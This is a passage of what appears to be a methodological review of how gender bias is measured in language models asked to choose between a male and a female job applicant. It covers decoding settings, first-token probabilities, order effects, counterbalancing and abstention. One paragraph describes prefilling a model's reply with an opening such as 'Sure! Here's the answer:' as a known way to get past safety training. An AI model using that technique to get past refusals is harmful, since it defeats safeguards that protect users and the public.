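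Decoding settings may explain much of this. Under greedy decoding, a model choosing between two titles always writes the more probable one, so there would be no noise and every cut-off would be at 50 per cent. The pattern therefore suggests that the models sampled their answers. A common sampling setting called top-*p* would also produce a cut-off at 20 per cent. It keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen total probability, and discards the rest before the draw. With a total of 0.8, it discards "Ms." whenever "Mr." has a probability of 0.8 or more. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi attribute the differences to the models, but it is hard to rule out the decoding software as the cause without knowing its settings.

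Sampling also explains why the index can rise so much when the analyst switches to a threshold. For example, a model might give the woman a probability of 0.6 on each of 50 nursing adverts and 0.4 on each of 50 building adverts. With sampling, it picks about 30 women and 20 men for the nursing jobs and the reverse for the building jobs, so the index is about 0.2. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the same probabilities gives every nursing job to a woman and every building job to a man, so the index is 1.

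Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi warn that written answers alone can be misleading, and they compare models using the thresholds. That is reasonable for showing which jobs a model associates with women, since the threshold removes random variation in the answers. But it also turns slight differences in probability between adverts into firm decisions. An employer who accepted whatever answer Llama 3 wrote would see segregation closer to 0.11, while one who ranked jobs by the model's probabilities and applied a cutoff would see closer to 0.30.

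The fall in Granite's index from 0.32 to 0.19 is harder to explain. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi argue that the sharp cut-off inflated the first figure, but a threshold is also a sharp cut-off.

### A lean that the chosen answers do not show

Taking only a model's top answer usually exaggerates a lean in a forced choice, but it can conceal one when the model may also abstain. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, found an example in Jev, a commercial decision model launched in September 2026. A decision model returns one of several listed answers, gives a probability for each, and writes no text.

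The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering is a collection of short questions about people that covers eleven categories, including gender identity, age and religion. In the ambiguous questions, the text does not say which of two people the question is about, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Jev gave that answer to these questions 99.5 per cent of the time.

The benchmark's standard bias score for ambiguous questions is

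score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × *s*,

where *s* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the answers that do name someone follow the stereotype. Suppose a model abstains on 99 questions out of 100 and gives a stereotyped answer to the last one. Its accuracy is 0.99 and *s* is 1, so its score is only 1 out of a possible 100. A model that nearly always abstains will nearly always look unbiased.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues then recalculated the score using the probability the model gave to each answer instead of the count of chosen answers. Jev's score rose in all eleven categories. It rose most for age, by 4.7 points from 2.9. For example, when asked whether a judge or a line cook speaks proper English, Jev gave a probability of 0.64 to abstaining, 0.36 to the judge and 0.00 to the cook.

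If the option to abstain were removed and the other two answers kept their proportions, Jev would name the judge almost every time. A forced choice removes that option, so it can expose a lean that the model's ordinary answers would never reveal. Only a test can show whether the proportions stay the same when the list of answers changes.

The hidden lean was small, with an average increase of 1.3 points across the eleven categories, and Jev reports its probabilities to only two decimal places. The other five decision models of this type in the audit showed the opposite pattern, with scores from probabilities at or below those from chosen answers. Their top answers were more stereotyped than their probabilities as a whole, much as greedy decoding turns a probability of 0.51 into a rate of 100 per cent. None of the questions was about choosing between job applicants, so the audit is better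 evidence about measurement than about hiring.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Researchers often estimate the choice probability by reading the probabilities of the permitted answers at the first token of the reply, without letting the model write the rest. This shortcut works if the model starts with its answer, but it can fail when the reply might begin another way.

Suppose a model starts with "Ms." with a probability of 0.3, with "Mr." with a probability of 0.2, and with "I would call" with a probability of 0.5. After "I would call", it continues with "Ms." 20 per cent of the time and with "Mr." 80 per cent of the time. Judged by the first token, the model favours the woman by three to two. The full probability of naming her adds up both routes:

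0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

The sum for the man is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Anyone reading complete answers would conclude that the model favours the man by three to two.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's most probable first token disagrees with the answer in its text. They asked six models 414 survey questions on public issues, presenting each question's options in ten different orders. The two differed 66.2 per cent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Some replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure", and others were refusals, which are common on sensitive questions. Stricter instructions reduced the disagreement in five of the six models but did not remove it.

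An example answer in the prompt could skew the first token further. When the example ended in "C", the first token from the largest Llama 2 model pointed to C about 85 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent under a strict instruction without an example. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options. A hiring prompt that illustrated the format with "Ms. X" could distort the probabilities in the same way.

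The follow-up study *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the questions, except in a model whose first tokens and written answers agreed. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens in current models.

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested newer models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Ministral in the same sizes as in the callback study. They distinguish two kinds of failure. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not a permitted answer. In misinterpretation, it looks like a permitted answer but means something else, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

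Their remedy is to write the beginning of the model's reply, for example "The correct option is:", so that the next token has to be the answer. On a test of general knowledge, this raised the share of Gemma's first tokens that were correct from 33.9 to 72.1 per cent. An instruction in the prompt raised it to 70.2 per cent. With the fixed opening, Llama 3.1 improved from 63.1 to 68.4 per cent, and Ministral improved by less than two points.

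These results are fairly reassuring about the callback study, whose prompt firmly specifies the format. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also took the probability of the title that appeared in the reply, so the number always refers to the written answer. If a reply started with other words, though, that number would be the probability of the title given those words, like the 20 per cent in the example above, and not the overall chance of naming the woman.

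Starting the model's reply with a fixed opening would make its choices between Mr. X and Ms. X more consistent in format, but it would also suppress refusals. The female callback rate would then include adverts on which the model would normally have abstained. Cappelletti and colleagues explain that the technique began as an attack on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" leads a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

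### When the interface hides the probabilities

Researchers can read every probability of a model they run on their own computers, as Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi did with their six. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet decide which probabilities to reveal. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark that tests moral reasoning with fables, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a forced choice if both titles are among them. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models in the benchmark returned no probabilities.

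Token probabilities have not become easier to obtain with newer models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, the form in which these interfaces report token probabilities. Another test in the thread still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log probabilities as "ignored" and gives a limit of one answer per request. The Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, adds that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, which also rules out greedy decoding.

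The probability of the final title would be of limited use with a reasoning model, even if the interface showed it, because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so I will choose Ms. X", the probability of "Ms." in the answer is close to 1, even if the reasoning could easily have gone the other way.

The alternative is to give the model the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and count how often it names the woman. This works whenever the model samples its answers, and it includes any variation in the reasoning. Smaller leans take more repetitions to detect. Ten answers to one advert can be enough to detect a strong lean, since a model choosing between the man and the woman with equal probability would name the woman nine or more times only about 1 per cent of the time. Distinguishing a probability of 0.51 from one of 0.50 on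 a single advert takes nearly 10,000 answers.

Across a large collection of adverts, two answers to each are enough to find out whether a rate of 50 per cent comes from indifference. If the woman's choice probability is *p*, two independent answers agree with a probability of

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Two sampled answers to the same advert agree about 50 per cent of the time if the model's probabilities of choosing the woman are all 0.51 or 0.49, and about 98 per cent of the time if they are all 0.99 or 0.01. The female callback rate is the same in both cases, but the rate of agreement distinguishes them. With greedy decoding, the two answers would nearly always agree, so repeating the question would not show how strongly the model leans.

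Repeated runs also show how much of a result is noise. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had models score 572 real CVs for 11 jobs, one CV at a time, and ran the whole test seven times without changing anything. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which accept only the default temperature when they use reasoning. Luna's label for a CV, "fit" or "not fit", differed from its most common label for that CV in 5.6 per cent of cases, and Sol's did in 1.7 per cent. Shortlists of five people were much less stable. On average, a single run left out 29.6 per cent of the candidates on Luna's typical shortlist and 18.3 per cent of those on Sol's.

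Differences of that size can hide a gender effect. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a line stating the candidate's gender, Luna scored women 0.33 points higher than men on a 100-point scale, and Jev scored them 0.12 points higher. Only Jev's difference was statistically significant. Jev's score for the same CV typically varied by about 0.5 points from run to run, while Luna's varied by about 4. Luna may have no gender preference or one larger than Jev's, and the experiment was not precise enough to tell.

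Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite evidence that language models overstate their confidence when they put it into words, so asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage may be unreliable. A researcher can instead gradually improve the man's qualifications until the model stops choosing the woman. This requires résumés, or at least a prompt that no longer describes the candidates as equal. It doesn't require access to probabilities, and it measures the preference in terms that matter to applicants, such as how many extra years of experience a man would need to overcome it.

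## The effect of which candidate is listed first

Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model answers it, but each repetition puts the same candidate first. If a model tends to pick whoever comes first, it will seem to favour men when Mr. X is listed first and women when Ms. X is. A researcher has to ask again with the order reversed to detect this.

### Reversing Mr. X and Ms. X

When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi put Ms. X first instead of Mr. X, the female callback rate rose by more than ten percentage points in four of their six models:

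| Model | Mr. X first | Ms. X first | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.39% | 99.86% | 50.6% |
| Qwen | 17.30% | 19.55% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.02% | 41.13% | 41.1% |
| Granite | 61.33% | 79.64% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 73.24% | 99.46% | 86.4% |
| Gemma | 87.33% | 99.17% | 93.3% |

Every model chose the woman more often when she was listed first, although the increase for Llama 3.1 is small enough to be due to chance. Ministral changed the most, going from the lowest female callback rate of the six models when Mr. X was listed first to the highest when Ms. X was.

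In their introduction, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi report callback rates for women ranging from 1.4 per cent for Ministral to 87.3 per cent for Gemma, but this range holds only when Mr. X is listed first. With Ms. X first, the rates range from 19.6 per cent for Qwen to 99.9 per cent for Ministral. The models still differ a great deal, but the lower end of the published range mostly reflects Ministral's tendency to pick the first candidate. The paper describes Ministral as strongly biased in favour of men, but the results with Ms. X first would equally support describing it as strongly biased in favour of women.

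The other five models favor the same gender whichever candidate is listed first. Gemma, Llama 3 and Granite name the woman more than half the time, and Qwen and Llama 3.1 name the man. The order does change how strong the preference is, by 26 points for Llama 3.

### A gender term and an order term

The average of the two orders is the simplest way to summarise such a pair of rates. Another is to estimate the effects of gender and order separately, using log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). They are 0 when *p* is 50 per cent, about 1.1 when it is 75 per cent and about 4.6 when it is 99 per cent. If *p* is the probability of choosing the woman, a simple model is:

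log-odds with Ms. X first = *g* + *b*

log-odds with Mr. X first = *g* − *b*

The gender term *g* is positive when the model leans towards the woman, and the order term *b* is positive when it leans towards the first candidate. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equations for language models that compare two texts, replacing *g* with the difference between the texts' scores. Cai, Fan and colleagues trace the approach to statistical work on paired comparisons from 1977.

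Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi do not use this model, but it can be applied to their published rates. For Ministral, the log-odds of choosing the woman are ln(0.0139/0.9861) = −4.26 with Mr. X first and ln(0.9986/0.0014) = 6.57 with Ms. X first. Half their sum gives *g* = 1.15, and half their difference gives *b* = 5.42. Without an order effect, log-odds of 1.15 would mean choosing the woman about 76 per cent of the time, which suggests a clear preference for women. The plain average of the two orders is 50.6 per cent, which suggests almost none.

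The plain average and the log-odds disagree because they treat rare outcomes differently. The woman won 1.39 per cent of the time when listed second, compared with 0.14 per cent for the man. The plain average depends on the difference between these rates, 1.25 percentage points, which puts the woman's overall win rate only 0.6 points above one half. The log-odds depend on their ratio, which is large because the woman won from second place about ten times as often as the man did.

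The two figures also measure different things. The average estimates how often the woman would be chosen if each candidate were equally likely to be listed first. The 76 per cent figure predicts how often she would be chosen if order had no influence, which no one can observe directly because one candidate always has to be listed first.

That prediction assumes that *g* and *b* are the same for every advert. Suppose instead that Ministral always picks the woman for 1.39 per cent of adverts, always picks the man for 0.14 per cent, and has no gender preference for the remaining 98.47 per cent, where it picks whoever is listed first. This would produce the same two callback rates. Without the order effect, those remaining adverts would split evenly and women would win 50.6 per cent overall, so the plain average would be correct, not the 76 per cent.

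Rates pooled over many different adverts cannot show which account is true, because the statistical model has two unknowns and only two rates to fit. It would fit them perfectly whatever produced them.

Ministral's choices for adverts that ask for a woman suggest that the second account is at least partly right. The agreement figures in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi imply that, when Mr. X was listed first, Ministral named the woman for roughly 3,100 of these 3,338 adverts. That is about two-thirds of all the adverts for which it named her. The estimate of *g* therefore depends a good deal on a small group of unusual adverts.

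Ministral followed requests for a man much less often when Ms. X was listed first. It named the man at most about 465 times in that order, although 3,065 adverts ask for a man, so it must have failed to follow at least about 2,600 of these requests.

The choice probabilities could answer the question. With the probability of choosing the woman in each order, an analyst can calculate *g* and *b* for each advert and see how much they vary. Written answers are less informative. Ministral's cut-off is about 37 per cent, so a candidate with a 30 per cent chance when listed second would hardly ever appear to win.

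There is some evidence that order effects vary between jobs. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares models with people on scenarios about men and women in different professions, with either the man or the woman first. The effect of order depended strongly on the profession in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but order made no significant difference among the human participants. The scenarios did not involve choosing whom to hire, but the results cast doubt on assuming the same order effect for every occupation.

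### First place, second place and the letter A

Order effects also appear when models compare full résumés. The 22 models that Rozado tested picked the first candidate 63.5 per cent of the time. This preference was statistically significant in 21 of them, while Google's gemini-2.0-flash-thinking tended to pick the second. The same models chose the female candidate 56.9 per cent of the time, so the order effect, about 0.55 in log-odds, was twice as large as the gender effect. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, also found that order usually had a larger effect than gender.

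Order may matter most when the candidates are equally qualified. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that models favour a position most strongly when the two options are close in quality. If the candidates are equal and the model has to name one, picking the first is a reasonable way to break the tie. But Yin and colleagues also found that order can lead a model to select a strictly worse option, so tie-breaking cannot be the whole explanation.

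Models can favour either position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three models compared summaries of texts in both orders. GPT-4o-mini chose the second position in both orders in 273 comparisons and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times in 794 comparisons and the first in only one. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which also used pairs of texts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The direction of the preference seems to depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so a correction estimated on one prompt may be wrong for another.

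Candidates' labels can also affect the choice. Rozado replaced the names on the résumés with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, so the models could no longer tell which candidate was the woman. Each pair appeared in both orders, but the models still chose Candidate A 52.3 per cent of the time. Twelve of the 22 models significantly preferred A and two preferred B. Because every man was labelled A, this could be mistaken for a small preference for men.

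When Rozado gave each label to men and women equally often, every model chose men and women equally often. This confirms that the procedure works and that the résumés did not favour either gender. The models may still have preferred a label, because a model that always answered "Candidate A" would also have produced this result.

The effects of an option's letter and its position are hard to separate because A usually comes before B. Mozo Quesada and colleagues separated them by swapping the letters but leaving the options in place. In questions about rich and poor people, this changed the choice made by Laya, one of the decision models they audited, in 8.7 per cent of cases. Swapping the options themselves changed it in 28.8 per cent, so most of the effect came from position.

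"Mr. X" and "Ms. X" are also labels, but a researcher cannot swap them between the candidates in the same way, because only the titles identify one candidate as a man and the other as a woman. Any tendency to choose the text "Ms. X" would therefore count as a preference for women.

### What counterbalancing repairs and what it hides

Counterbalancing, which here means asking about every pair in both orders and averaging the results, prevents an order effect alone from making a model with no gender preference look biased towards men or women. For such a model, the woman's chance of being chosen when she is listed first and her chance when she is listed second add up to 100 per cent, so their average is 50 per cent.

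The average can still make a real preference look smaller than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out by how much, for language models that compare two texts. Let *D* be the share of times the model picks the first of two equally good options, minus the share of times it picks the second. When the preference is small, averaging multiplies it, in log-odds, by about

1 − *D*².

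If a model picks the first of two equally qualified candidates 90 per cent of the time, *D* is 0.8 and the test shows only about 36 per cent of the model's gender preference. The listing order then decides most pairs, as a much better résumé does in a name-swapping test.

Rozado's pooled figures give a *D* of 0.27, which leaves about 93 per cent of the preference. Order effects therefore probably reduced the average preference across the 22 models only slightly, though the reduction was larger in models with stronger order effects. For Ministral, *D* is about 0.99 and only about 2 per cent of the preference remains.

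Liu and colleagues checked the formula on real comparisons by estimating how strongly each model responded to quality, first without an order term and then with one. In 15 models, the ratio of the two estimates closely matched the formula's prediction. But including an order term can fail to recover a preference when order decides nearly every answer, because too few answers are left to show what else the model responds to. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, picked the first text more than 99 per cent of the time, and its estimated response to quality was zero even with the order term.

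In the extreme case the model ignores the candidates altogether. The three imaginary models below all look perfectly balanced after counterbalancing:

| Behaviour | Women chosen, Mr. X first | Women chosen, Ms. X first | Average | Pairs in which the same person wins both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first candidate | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 50% |
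| Picks the woman for half the jobs and the man for the rest, in either order | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, call the first pattern position lock. They compare it to a student who marks the first option on every question without reading it. If an examiner reverses the options on half the papers, the student will have chosen each option exactly half the time, and the examiner may conclude that the student weighed them evenly.

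Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, such as trade-offs at work, and required a one-letter answer. They asked each question 40 times and swapped the labels A and B in half of the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so each side was chosen 20 times. They called a model locked on a dilemma if its most common letter was the same under both labellings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus on 11 and GPT-5.5 on none.

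Some apparent locks are due to chance. If a model gave 20 random answers under each labelling, A would have a majority 41.2 per cent of the time, B would have one equally often, and the rest would be ties. The same letter would therefore win under both labellings with a probability of 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or on about 6 of 18 dilemmas. Opus's 11 locks are clearly above that number, but the 9 for Claude Sonnet 5 are not clearly above it.

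The lock also depended on how Won and colleagues ran the models. When DeepSeek could reason before answering, its locked share fell from 100 to 22 per cent. Opus's fell from 61 to 22 per cent after a change of software and settings that also allowed more reasoning. But reasoning does not always reduce the effect of order. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer with the order of the options in 40 to 67 per cent of questions, depending on the topic, when it reasoned first, and in 18 to 27 per cent when it did not.

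Mozo Quesada and colleagues also found a real case that closely resembles Ministral's. They showed models two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so its probability of picking the stereotypical sentence was 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average of 0.50 looks neutral, but the model was hardly distinguishing between the sentences. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 0.826 in one order and 0.807 in the other, so its average does describe how it answers.

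### Reporting both orders and who wins in both

A study should therefore report the female callback rate separately for each order, and the share of pairs in which the model chooses the same candidate in both orders.

Sometimes the two rates nearly determine that share. Gemma named the man for 12.67 per cent of adverts when he came first and for 0.83 per cent when he came second. If the second group of adverts lies entirely within the first, Gemma's choice changed on 11.8 per cent of adverts. If the groups do not overlap, it changed on 13.5 per cent. The same reasoning gives limits for all six models, leaving aside the few abstentions:

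| Model | Adverts on which the choice changed with the order |
|---|---|
| Ministral | 98.5% to 98.8% |
| Llama 3 | 26.2% to 27.3% |
| Gemma | 11.8% to 13.5% |
| Granite | 18.3% to 59.0% |
| Qwen | 2.3% to 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.1% to 82.2% |

When the two candidates swapped places, Ministral chose the same person on less than 2 per cent of adverts. Llama 3 switched to the other person on about a quarter of them, far less often than it does in some other comparisons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 compared pairs of answers to questions, and 76.2 per cent of its verdicts failed to reverse when the answers swapped places.

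The rates are least informative for Llama 3.1, which Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi chose for their detailed analyses partly because its callback rate was so stable. It named the woman for about 41 per cent of adverts in each order, but these could be the same adverts both times or two entirely different sets. Large order effects could therefore cancel out and leave the rate unchanged. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant overall preference for either position, but did show one on 24 of the 29 individual questions.

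Such extreme cancelling seems unlikely for Llama 3.1, since the words in the adverts explained about half the variation in its choice probabilities when Mr. X came first. Repeating the analysis with Ms. X first and checking whether the same words favour the woman would be a much better test than comparing the two totals.

The share of pairs in which the model picks the same person in both orders should be compared with the share expected by chance, because sampled answers also vary at random. Asking the model several times in each order reduces this noise.

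When a model is locked on many items, Won and colleagues recommend also reporting its results on the remaining items. Opus looked fairly noncommittal over all 18 dilemmas, scoring 0.34 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same side, but it scored 0.62 on the seven where its answer followed the content. The equivalent in a hiring test is the female callback rate among adverts where the model picks the same person in both orders. For Ministral, that rate would cover at most about 5,100 of the 332,044 adverts, and many of those 5,100 ask for a woman outright, so we could infer little from it about the rest.

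## Ties, refusals and the effect of forcing an answer

The correct answer about two equally qualified candidates is "neither", but a forced choice doesn't allow it. The answer then depends on how the model breaks ties. It may take the first candidate, choose at random, or favour one gender. Ministral named the first candidate for more than 98 per cent of the adverts, which may be its way of breaking ties rather than a defect.

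Abstentions can have different meanings. "They are equal" is a judgement about the candidates, "it depends" is a request for more information, and a refusal gives no judgement. Researchers' results differ partly because they have offered models different versions of these answers.

### Picking the first option when neither is better

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made models choose between two options labelled A and B, and showed each pair in both orders. For some pairs, a model such as GPT-4o answered "A" both times. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. In support, they could predict a model's other choices better when they averaged the two orders, which counts "A" both times as an even split.

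If that is right, Ministral was indifferent about most adverts. But averaging would also help with a model that answers "A" by default and never compares the options. Offering a tie could distinguish between the two explanations, because an indifferent model should switch to "equal", while a model that answers "A" by default may still answer "A".

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank four applications at a time for jobs, loans or medical treatment, and allowed ties. The models tied all four every time when the applications were identical except for names that suggested different races. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties did not come from special caution about race. The models never tied all four when the applications differed in quality.

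Vohra and Ravikiran argue that a strict ranking of identical applications would be arbitrary, and that only position would affect it systematically. They did not test this, because they left out the version that forced a choice. The claim is not true of every model, since in the callback study Gemma mostly chose the woman and Qwen mostly chose the man, whichever was listed first. Those two models are older and much smaller than the five that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, so the five may break ties differently.

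### Equal résumés with and without the option to abstain

Castleman and colleagues tested nine models on their reworded copies of the same résumé, both with and without the option to abstain. When abstaining was an option, they told the model to answer "ABSTAIN" if the two résumés were equally qualified, and warned it not to favour the first candidate. The table gives the share of equal pairs on which each model abstained. The last column is for real résumés posted on Reddit, which Castleman and colleagues edited to fit the job.

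| Model | Software engineer | Nurse practitioner | Software engineer, real résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 61% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 46% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 54% | 82% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 94% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 84% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

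The smallest models usually named a winner between equal candidates, despite instructions in the prompt not to. Castleman and colleagues suspect that this happens because models are trained to answer questions decisively.

A high abstention rate does not prove that a model recognises equality, since it may abstain too readily. Llama 3.3 70B also abstained on about a quarter of the software pairs in which one candidate was clearly better. The rates depend on the wording of the prompt too. Gemma 3 12B's rate for software engineers rose from 37 to 89 per cent when Castleman and colleagues rephrased the prompt by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 95 to 72 per cent when a language model rephrased it. The researchers describe the results as similar across prompts, which is fair for the average over the nine models but not for every model.

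When Castleman and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models chose White men least often and women more often than men. For a sales job that required German, these differences were smaller or reversed. GPT-5 chose all the groups at nearly equal rates. Larger models did not reliably choose more evenly, and Castleman and colleagues single out Claude Sonnet 4 as an example. When it could abstain, that model did so on 95 per cent of pairs of equally qualified software candidates, so it would rarely make these uneven choices if the employer accepted ties.

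Women kept a small lead when the models could abstain. These are averages over the nine models for pairs of one man and one woman:

| Job | Man chosen | Woman chosen | Abstained | Women's share of the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioner | 13% | 15% | 71% | 54% |
| Wind turbine technician | 16% | 22% | 62% | 58% |

The paper also gives figures for software engineers, but the same numbers appear in its results by race, probably through a copying error, so it is safer to leave them out. Across the 18 combinations of model and job in the table, the models chose women more often in 11, men more often in two, and both equally often in five. Some of the differences are tiny. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the woman in 2 per cent of the nursing pairs and the man in 1 per cent.

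How Castleman and colleagues signalled gender also seems to matter. With names as the cue, models that could abstain chose White men in 10 per cent of equal pairs and each of the other three groups in 11 or 12 per cent. With awards and memberships, they chose White men in 14 per cent, White women in 22, Black men in 24 and Black women in 25. Most of the other groups' lead over White men therefore comes from awards and memberships, the cues that are hardest to separate from merit. With names alone, these models showed little sign of preferring women.

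### A large gap that vanished when ties were allowed

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on which answers are permitted. The study varied the candidates' ethnic background, not their gender, so its numbers cannot be applied to men and women, but its method is the same as in a forced choice between Mr. X and Ms. X.

Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a section headed "Additional Information". One version was neutral. The others suggested that the candidate was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese, through details such as community work and interests. Nine downloadable models of 8 to 36 billion parameters compared pairs of résumés, using greedy decoding. One prompt forbade ties, another allowed them and a third encouraged them. In total, Chen and Xiao collected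 41,717 comparisons.

Seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 per cent of comparisons when ties were allowed. When forced to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the candidate presented first. In forced comparisons with an Anglo candidate, the other candidates were chosen only 39 per cent as often as the Anglo candidates, a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so an auditor who saw only the forced comparisons would report a serious problem.

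Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious and attribute it to the format of the test. One piece of evidence is a forced comparison between each résumé and a copy without the additional section. The models chose the résumé with a neutral section over the copy 64.8 per cent of the time, and those with an ethnically marked section 58.8 to 63.4 per cent of the time. They seem to have favoured the résumé that looked more complete, whatever background it suggested.

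"Spurious" may still be too strong. In the comparisons with the shorter copy, each pair appeared in both orders, which cancels a preference for whichever came first. If Chen and Xiao also reversed the pairs with an Anglo candidate, position alone could not have produced 0.39, and something in the text must have affected the choice. Greedy decoding could then have turned a slight preference into a large gap. The experiment shows that most of these models would rarely act on such a preference if they could declare a tie, but it does not rule out that the preference existed.

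A similar disagreement arose over an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues, whose forced choices suggested that models value lives in some countries more than in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that this result was partly due to the lack of a neutral answer. They had models answer on a four-point scale without a neutral midpoint and on a five-point scale with one. The four-point scale again produced a ranking of countries, while scores on the five-point scale were much more uniform.

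### Evidence that the lean survives a neutral option

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, reached a different conclusion. They gave ten models forced-choice questions from five collections about bias, presented the options in both orders, and collected 25 answers to each prompt. Then they added a third option, "Prefer not to answer", and measured the lean among the answers that did not abstain. They report that the extra option rarely shifted the lean by more than five percentage points, and warn that a model that often abstains may still be biased.

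The detailed results are less uniform than this summary. The lean moved by at least five points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and question set. Most of the small shifts came from sets in which the models seldom used the neutral option. In one of these, the models had to say which of two sentences described something more unusual. The ten models chose "Prefer not to answer" in 0.4 to 19.6 per cent of cases, so the option could have little effect on the lean.

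DiscrimEvalGen, the question set closest to hiring, contains questions about which of two people should receive something desirable, without enough information to decide. When offered a neutral option, nine of the ten models declined to answer more than 80 per cent of these questions. Among the remaining choices, the lean towards one gender fell by more than five points in four models and rose by more than five points in two. The largest change was in Llama 3.1 70B, which chose the favoured gender about 89 per cent of the time without the neutral option and about 66 per cent with it.

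Even that fall may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Marcuzzi and colleagues counted a prompt as an even split if all 25 answers to it were neutral. Suppose a model always declines half of the questions and always picks the woman for the other half. Every candidate it picks is a woman, but this method would put the women's share at 75 per cent. A model that abstains more will tend to look more balanced, even if its remaining choices are as one-sided as before.

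Chen and Xiao disagree with Marcuzzi and colleagues less than it first appears, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and Xiao counted how often models abstain, while Marcuzzi and colleagues looked at which way models lean when they choose. A model could tie 95 per cent of pairs and pick the woman in four-fifths of the rest, which would fit both sets of results. An employer who accepted the ties would see the model pick the woman in 4 per cent of pairs and the man in 1 per cent, a gap of three percentage points. An employer who forbade ties might see a gap of 60 points, if the model split the tied pairs in the same proportions.

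The neutral answers also differ in meaning. "Tie" is a natural answer about two nearly identical résumés, while "Prefer not to answer" does not imply that the candidates are equal, and a model may choose it because the question is sensitive. Marcuzzi and colleagues also told their models to reason step by step before answering, which generally strengthened the lean in comparisons. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi asked for two words and no reasoning, so the size of the effect may not be the same with their prompt.

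*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) offered 24 models both "equal" and "depends" as answers to questions about abstract values, such as whether privacy or truthfulness should take priority when the two conflict. Depending on the model, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral. In a second test, the models had to choose between two actions in a detailed dilemma. The Llama models mostly picked a side, while some small Mistral models gave neutral answers almost every time.

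Mahajan and colleagues also checked whether the values a model endorsed in the abstract predicted its decisions in the dilemmas. They compared the two rankings of values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract test allowed neutral answers and the dilemmas still forced a choice.

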